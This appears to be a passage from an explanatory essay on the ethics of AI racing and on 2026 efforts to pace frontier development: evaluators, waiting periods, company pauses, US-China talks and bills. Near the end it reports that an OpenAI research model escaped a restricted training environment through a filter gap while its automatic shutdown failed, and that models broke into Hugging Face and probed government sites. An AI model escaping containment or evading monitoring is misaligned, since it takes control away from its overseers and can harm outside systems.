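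Glover illustrated this with a story about 100 villagers who each have a plate of 100 beans, and 100 bandits who come to rob them. If each bandit takes a whole plate, each has plainly deprived one villager of lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the plates end up empty. He concluded that each bandit has still done one lunch's worth of harm.

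Like the bandits, AI companies can each make a difference too small to notice. If several companies each bring dangerous models a few weeks closer, together they may use up the year that safety researchers needed. Each company's few weeks should count as a few weeks, not as zero, so Glover's principle is most useful for judging the third premise.

Other philosophers think some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them anyway. Williams also described Jim, a traveler who comes upon a soldier about to kill twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen if Jim shoots one, and many people who normally oppose killing the innocent think Jim may accept. The philosopher Victor Tadros changed the story so that only one villager is in danger and the soldier offers Jim some jellybeans to kill that villager. The villager dies either way, but Tadros says it is surely wrong for Jim to shoot.

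The jellybeans case is a strong objection to the weaker, "no difference" version of replaceability. It is less damaging to an AI company, because of a distinction that Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* draws for arms dealers. Jim has to kill the villager to earn the jellybeans, whereas a dealer gets paid even if nobody fires the weapons. An AI company likewise profits without needing anyone to come to harm, and its product has many good uses. A better complaint is that the company exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Critics can make this complaint even if another company would have exposed people to the same risk.

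### When every rival says the same

Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit (1984) used cases like this in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself makes no difference.

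On that view, two AI companies could both be acting wrongly even if each is right that the other would have gone ahead. But Parfit (1988) later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he labeled very rough, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together. He now thought it was enough to consider the effects of each person's own act.

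However, a company's decision can affect its rivals, and in practice this matters more than which of Parfit's views is right. In the numerical example, the rival's 90% chance of success seemed fixed. Suppose instead that the rival is working so hard only because it expects the developer to compete, and that its chance would fall to 60% if the developer credibly stayed out. Staying out would then carry a risk of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, lower than the 0.15 from joining. If each side races because it assumes the other will build the technology regardless, each gives the other evidence for that assumption, much as in the models where racing and restraint are both stable.

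Amodei would reply that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple and the rewards too large for anyone's restraint to matter. This argument is fairly convincing for a small company among many, but weaker for the company or country in the lead, because others set their pace partly by what it does.

Any developer can make this argument, too. Altman used it about Google, OpenAI's founders used it about one another, and a Chinese company could use it about American ones. One developer may really be more careful than the rest, but when two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken. If the developer in the example is exactly as dangerous as its rival, joining raises the risk from 0.18 to 0.20, even if its entry doesn't make anyone hurry. A developer's sincere belief that it is more careful is therefore weak evidence for the second premise, because careless companies could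 believe the same thing just as sincerely.

### What arms dealers would have to know

Governments have long defended selling weapons to repressive regimes by arguing that someone else would sell them anyway, and critics have examined this use of the argument more closely than most. After the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the source of the gas was "rather immaterial" because the police could buy it from the United States.

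Christensen replies that the existence of other sellers is not enough to show that a British sale makes no difference. Hammond would have needed to know whether they could supply the same quantity at the same time and price, and whether their governments might refuse permission. A cheaper British product could leave the buyer with money for more weapons. Britain also sometimes issued licenses that set no limit on the quantity sold, and a government can't know that sales make no difference if it doesn't know how much its companies are selling. Christensen thinks officials should presume that a sale makes a difference until they have evidence that it doesn't, since buyers usually choose a seller for a reason.

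Customers cannot always switch suppliers easily, either. Yousif's *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth* cites research by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, which found that countries can change arms suppliers, but that doing so is expensive and makes their militaries less effective.

People also use the "someone worse" argument to defend selling arms to dictators. They say it is better for a dictator to buy from a democracy than from Russia or China, because the democracy gains some influence and its rivals lose the revenue. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen replies that an additional seller tends to drive down prices, that the democracy's weapons may be better than the alternatives, and that a country that sells to a dictator can no longer persuade others to refuse. He concedes that lower prices also reduce what rival sellers earn, which somewhat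 supports the argument.

All three of his answers have counterparts in AI. A new developer adds to the pressure to hurry. If its researchers are unusually talented, it may also advance the technology faster than the company it displaces, so the qualities that attract investors make it less replaceable. Training a larger model also makes it harder for the developer to persuade others to hold back. AI developers have a better defense than arms dealers in one respect, because they can publish safety research that their rivals use, whereas selling tear gas to the police doesn't make the next seller more humane.

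### Who decides who is worse?

People who make the replaceability argument usually have something to gain from it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* suggests that this explains much of the argument's appeal, since people want to believe that a profitable act is also moral. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive partly because it doesn't discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate.

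Amodei recognizes the general problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he listed AI companies as a source of danger, just after authoritarian governments, and called it "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say so. He also argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

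A company may have a motive to believe it is safer than its rivals, but that doesn't make the belief false. A company run by people who worry about the danger may well be safer than one run by people who dismiss it. But the company should not be the only judge. Outsiders can compare how long developers test their models, what they disclose and whether they keep their promises. If a company's case for existing is that it is safer than its rivals, it has a particular reason to welcome these comparisons.

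People can also disagree about what "worse" means. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes Amodei's fear of China by pointing out that authoritarian rule describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't by itself make it a threat to others. This usefully corrects the assumption that a democracy must be the safer developer, but the worry remains, because a government with few checks at home would also have fewer people able to stop it from misusing AI abroad. The danger of losing control of a system, however, may depend less on the form of government than on how carefully the developers work, so a democracy in a hurry could be worse than a more careful authoritarian state.

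### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Within two months, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized it could produce an enormous explosion. He thought scientists should not build such weapons and tried to put the idea out of his mind, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

Joseph Rotblat began work on an atomic bomb in Liverpool after Germany invaded Poland. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he wanted Britain to have the weapon so that nobody would use it. He thought that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat says this argument allowed him to "still my conscience". It was reasonable at the time, because Germany had excellent physicists and nobody outside the country knew how far they had got.

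He joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. He soon saw that his fear was probably groundless, because the Americans were still far from a bomb despite a vast effort and intact industry, while Germany was losing the war. He kept working because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

In March, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In the *Rotblat Account*, from his 1985 essay, he calls this a disagreeable shock. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany. Groves evidently had a different reason for building the bomb from the one that had brought Rotblat to the project.

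Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build an atomic bomb long before. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem not to have pressed the point with their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, says that fear of a German bomb was already easing in 1943 as Germany's armies retreated, while many of the scientists began to worry about the world after the war.

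Rotblat later asked why the others stayed. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

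The scientists who pointed to Japan had a new and possibly good reason to continue, but it meant building a bomb to use, when they had joined to deter one. Japan was not close to building its own, so they were now hurrying because of the war rather than a race. Some of them might have refused to start work on those terms in 1939. By late 1944, the laboratories and factories existed, and the work could continue without anyone having to make that choice again.

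Secrecy also kept people from discussing the change. Rotblat, the one person who acted on the news, could not use it to start a debate because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat's story is limited evidence, because he told it decades later and he is its hero. But he admits that he stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt his reason for being there. He also wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

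An AI company's reasons could expire in the same way. A reckless rival might fall far behind or become more careful, but the company would still have its investors, data centers and staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He doesn't name a test result that would convince the company, and Anthropic warned in its 2023 essay that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. A developer that hurries because of a rival could write down in advance how large a lead it would need to stop hurrying, and ask someone with no stake in the company to check whether it has that lead.

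## Can AI developers slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

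The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably explains much of its support. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed that letter and founded xAI the same year.

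Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the 2026 statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counts about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's among the signers. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The signatures show strong support among senior researchers, but not what most employees think.

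Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits a stag hunt equally well. A company might sign it because it would gladly slow down alongside the others, or because it hoped to keep racing while they waited. The companies' later behavior is therefore better evidence of their intentions than their signatures are.

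### Why the calls came in 2026

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next version. It can happen to different degrees. For example, developers have used models for years to write code that filters training data. In the most extreme form, a model would design and train its successor without human help, and the successor would do the same.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first leading developer to call for a way to coordinate a global pause. Code is only part of research, so Claude was not necessarily doing 80% of the work of improving itself. But the figure is consistent with Amodei's view in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

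A simple example shows why this made people hurry to discuss slowing down. Suppose a developer needs eight months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The first four models arrive after 8, 12, 14 and 15 months, and all later models arrive before 16 months have passed. Safety researchers who need four months to study each model can finish studying only the first before the next one arrives.

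Real progress would run into other limits, such as the supply of chips, so it is unlikely to follow this pattern exactly. But even a milder version would leave officials very little time to negotiate a slowdown after they saw the need for one. It would also make each company less willing to wait, because a small lead could soon become a large one. Rivals may therefore find it hardest to agree on pacing when it would help most, which is why the signers wanted the tools ready in advance.

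### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies had endorsed its direction by 7 p.m. Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed to the right path but its details still needed work.

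OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. Three days earlier, Lehane (2026) had said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would push for mandatory national safety requirements. Meta was the main exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The leaders agreed that development should slow down, but not on what pace was too fast, when to start, or what would happen to a company that didn't slow down. The vaccine makers' 2020 pledge was almost as vague, but each company still needed a regulator's permission to sell its vaccine. The AI companies also had a political reason to sound cautious. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to act against AI before then.

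Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says the companies and governments need not take in order:

- Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

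### Evaluators with desks

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Pacing needs something like this because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts to train one or whether its researchers are already using an unreleased model to build the next one.

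Anthropic committed to the idea on 12 September, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the testing organization, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In this case, OpenAI copied the precaution within weeks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

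Amodei compares the AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He asks who will pay the evaluators, and expects that people who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

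Some early evidence goes against the claim that evaluators will simply please their hosts. In a review published in October, METR agreed with an Anthropic risk report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Karpf is still right about power. An evaluator can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but it can't stop a training run, and the company can end the arrangement.

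### Who would set the standards?

The leaders also disagree about what kind of body should set common standards. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release. Hassabis prefers something like FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves under government oversight, and would start with voluntary reviews. Altman favors an international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would reward cooperation with access to AI models and markets.

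Only Amodei's version could clearly stop a company that refused to cooperate. Legal power alone is not enough, though. The FAA had legal power over the 737 MAX but had handed most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. Hassabis's version could start sooner because companies could join before Congress acted, but careless companies would have the least reason to join.

### A waiting period

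The most specific proposal for limiting speed came in Amodei's second essay, on 30 November. Under it, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it considerably. Evaluators could use the time to look for problems before they could carry over to future models.

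In the earlier example, a wait has a larger effect as progress speeds up. The table assumes, too generously, that all work on the next model stops during the wait:

| Model | Arrives with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 12.5 | Month 14.5 |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 14.9 | Month 19 |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 16.4 | Month 22.5 |

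Adding 75 days lengthens the four-month step between the first two models by about 60%, but it more than triples the one-month step between the last two. No two models could arrive less than 75 days apart. The rule would therefore slow developers relatively little if progress stayed slow, and would restrain them most if progress accelerated sharply.

Researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. A wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates, and the range around them is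 very wide. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

That assumption matters because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make many improvements, each too small to count as significant, and never have to wait. Someone would have to decide when the improvements added up to a new model, and only people inside the company could see whether its researchers had started using the model early. The rule therefore depends on having good embedded evaluators.

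Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it will apply after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier". Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. He also thinks it is useful practice, though two weeks is short for a serious investigation.

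### What the companies delayed

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some work in 2026. Anthropic's delay involved pretraining, the long first stage of training. Two of OpenAI's delays involved reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between late July and mid-August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring after the Hugging Face incident |
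| Same period | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that models behave as intended |
| From 7 August | Work on OpenAI's Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Until each activity met them | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities |
| From late September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until fixes had passed further tests | A model had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September |
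| November to January 2027 | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |

The Astra delay is the best evidence that a rule written in advance can slow a company down. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. On 6 August 2026, after tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing activities that did not meet its stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and that OpenAI told the government about it voluntarily. OpenAI has since released a version of Astra to the public.

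The September pause was less reassuring. An OpenAI research model that was supposed to stay offline found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts only a month earlier.

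OpenAI said it would restart training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI decided to scrap the training run of the model that had escaped and start a new one.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had raised its standard for the next generation and did not yet meet it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. This makes the delay more credible as a safety measure, since a company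 that was only waiting for chips would not have needed to reassign staff.

### Did rivals match the delays, and what did they cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down together. OpenAI paused after its own incidents and test results, and Anthropic's delay began in November. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX delayed a model in response. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The essay was a further sign of agreement, but it did not commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

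In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

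Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Lifland, however, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right. Anthropic may release its next product weeks later than planned and lose sales, but because its researchers go on improving their methods in the meantime, dangerous capabilities may be delayed very little.

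Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the research. He is skeptical of rules that halt a model until someone shows it is safe, because nobody yet knows how to assess that risk without contested judgments.

### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because this usually raises prices. An agreement between AI companies to release weaker models or delay their releases could look very similar. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, named antitrust as one of the obstacles. By late September, the calls for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

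According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. He is right about much of what happened in 2026, because a company can delay its own model, invite evaluators or publish its safety methods without making an agreement with a rival. A joint promise to hold back training would carry much more legal risk, but it would help most if each company will wait only when the others do. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal.

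### Who gains from a slower race?

Sacks suspected the companies' motives from the start. Late on 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Their later delays partly met his challenge. OpenAI delayed only after another escape, but Anthropic held back its next model though no incident had forced it to.

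Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that his commercial ambitions come first. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale, and that the proposals would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for the sale, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June call for a pause mechanism.

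This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it applies to some of the proposals more than others. Compulsory audits favor a company that already pays for them. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because the company with the best model couldn't use it while others caught up. Anthropic was among the leaders when it proposed the waiting period, so simple self-interest doesn't explain that part of its plan well.

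### What the United States and China have agreed

Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. In his view, democracies can slow down by themselves only as much as the American lead allows. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

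Lifland estimates that if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, waiting 60 to 90 days would shorten a seven-month lead over them by about two months by the time AI could automate AI research. The loss would grow to three and a half to five months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Some lead would remain, but it would leave little room for further delay.

Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, more than any American lead could provide. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The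 disagreement between Lifland and Amodei depends mainly on how long alignment research will take. If an extra year or two is enough, the United States can do much of the work before any treaty. The AI Futures Project has also become less firm about which steps should come first, and *How to pace the US frontier* says that it may be good to begin with domestic rules.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors could count missiles, but nobody has shown that they could reliably check how a foreign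 laboratory uses its own models.

In September, the two governments agreed to something more modest than any of these. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts, according to Condon. Amodei describes one result as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But it doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI. Trump told reporters soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China.

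The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also seems to do little to limit speed. Amodei writes that it "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators across the industry. In the same essay, he asks for a law to require such evaluators, which suggests that the accord does not.

### Which bills would limit speed?

By early December, members of Congress had put forward several proposals, but none had become law. The newsletter Transformer compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a stricter bill, which Reason magazine described in November.

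| Proposal | Main requirement | Would it limit the speed of development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | It could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
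| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and its "precursors" | Yes, it would pause advanced AI development |

Requiring approval only before release leaves out what developers do with their models internally. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, so a company waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act could keep advancing in private. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. In June, officials took only about a day to decide on the restrictions that led his company to withdraw two models for several weeks, which is a strong argument for such a procedure.

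The SAFE AI Act comes closest to his proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years.
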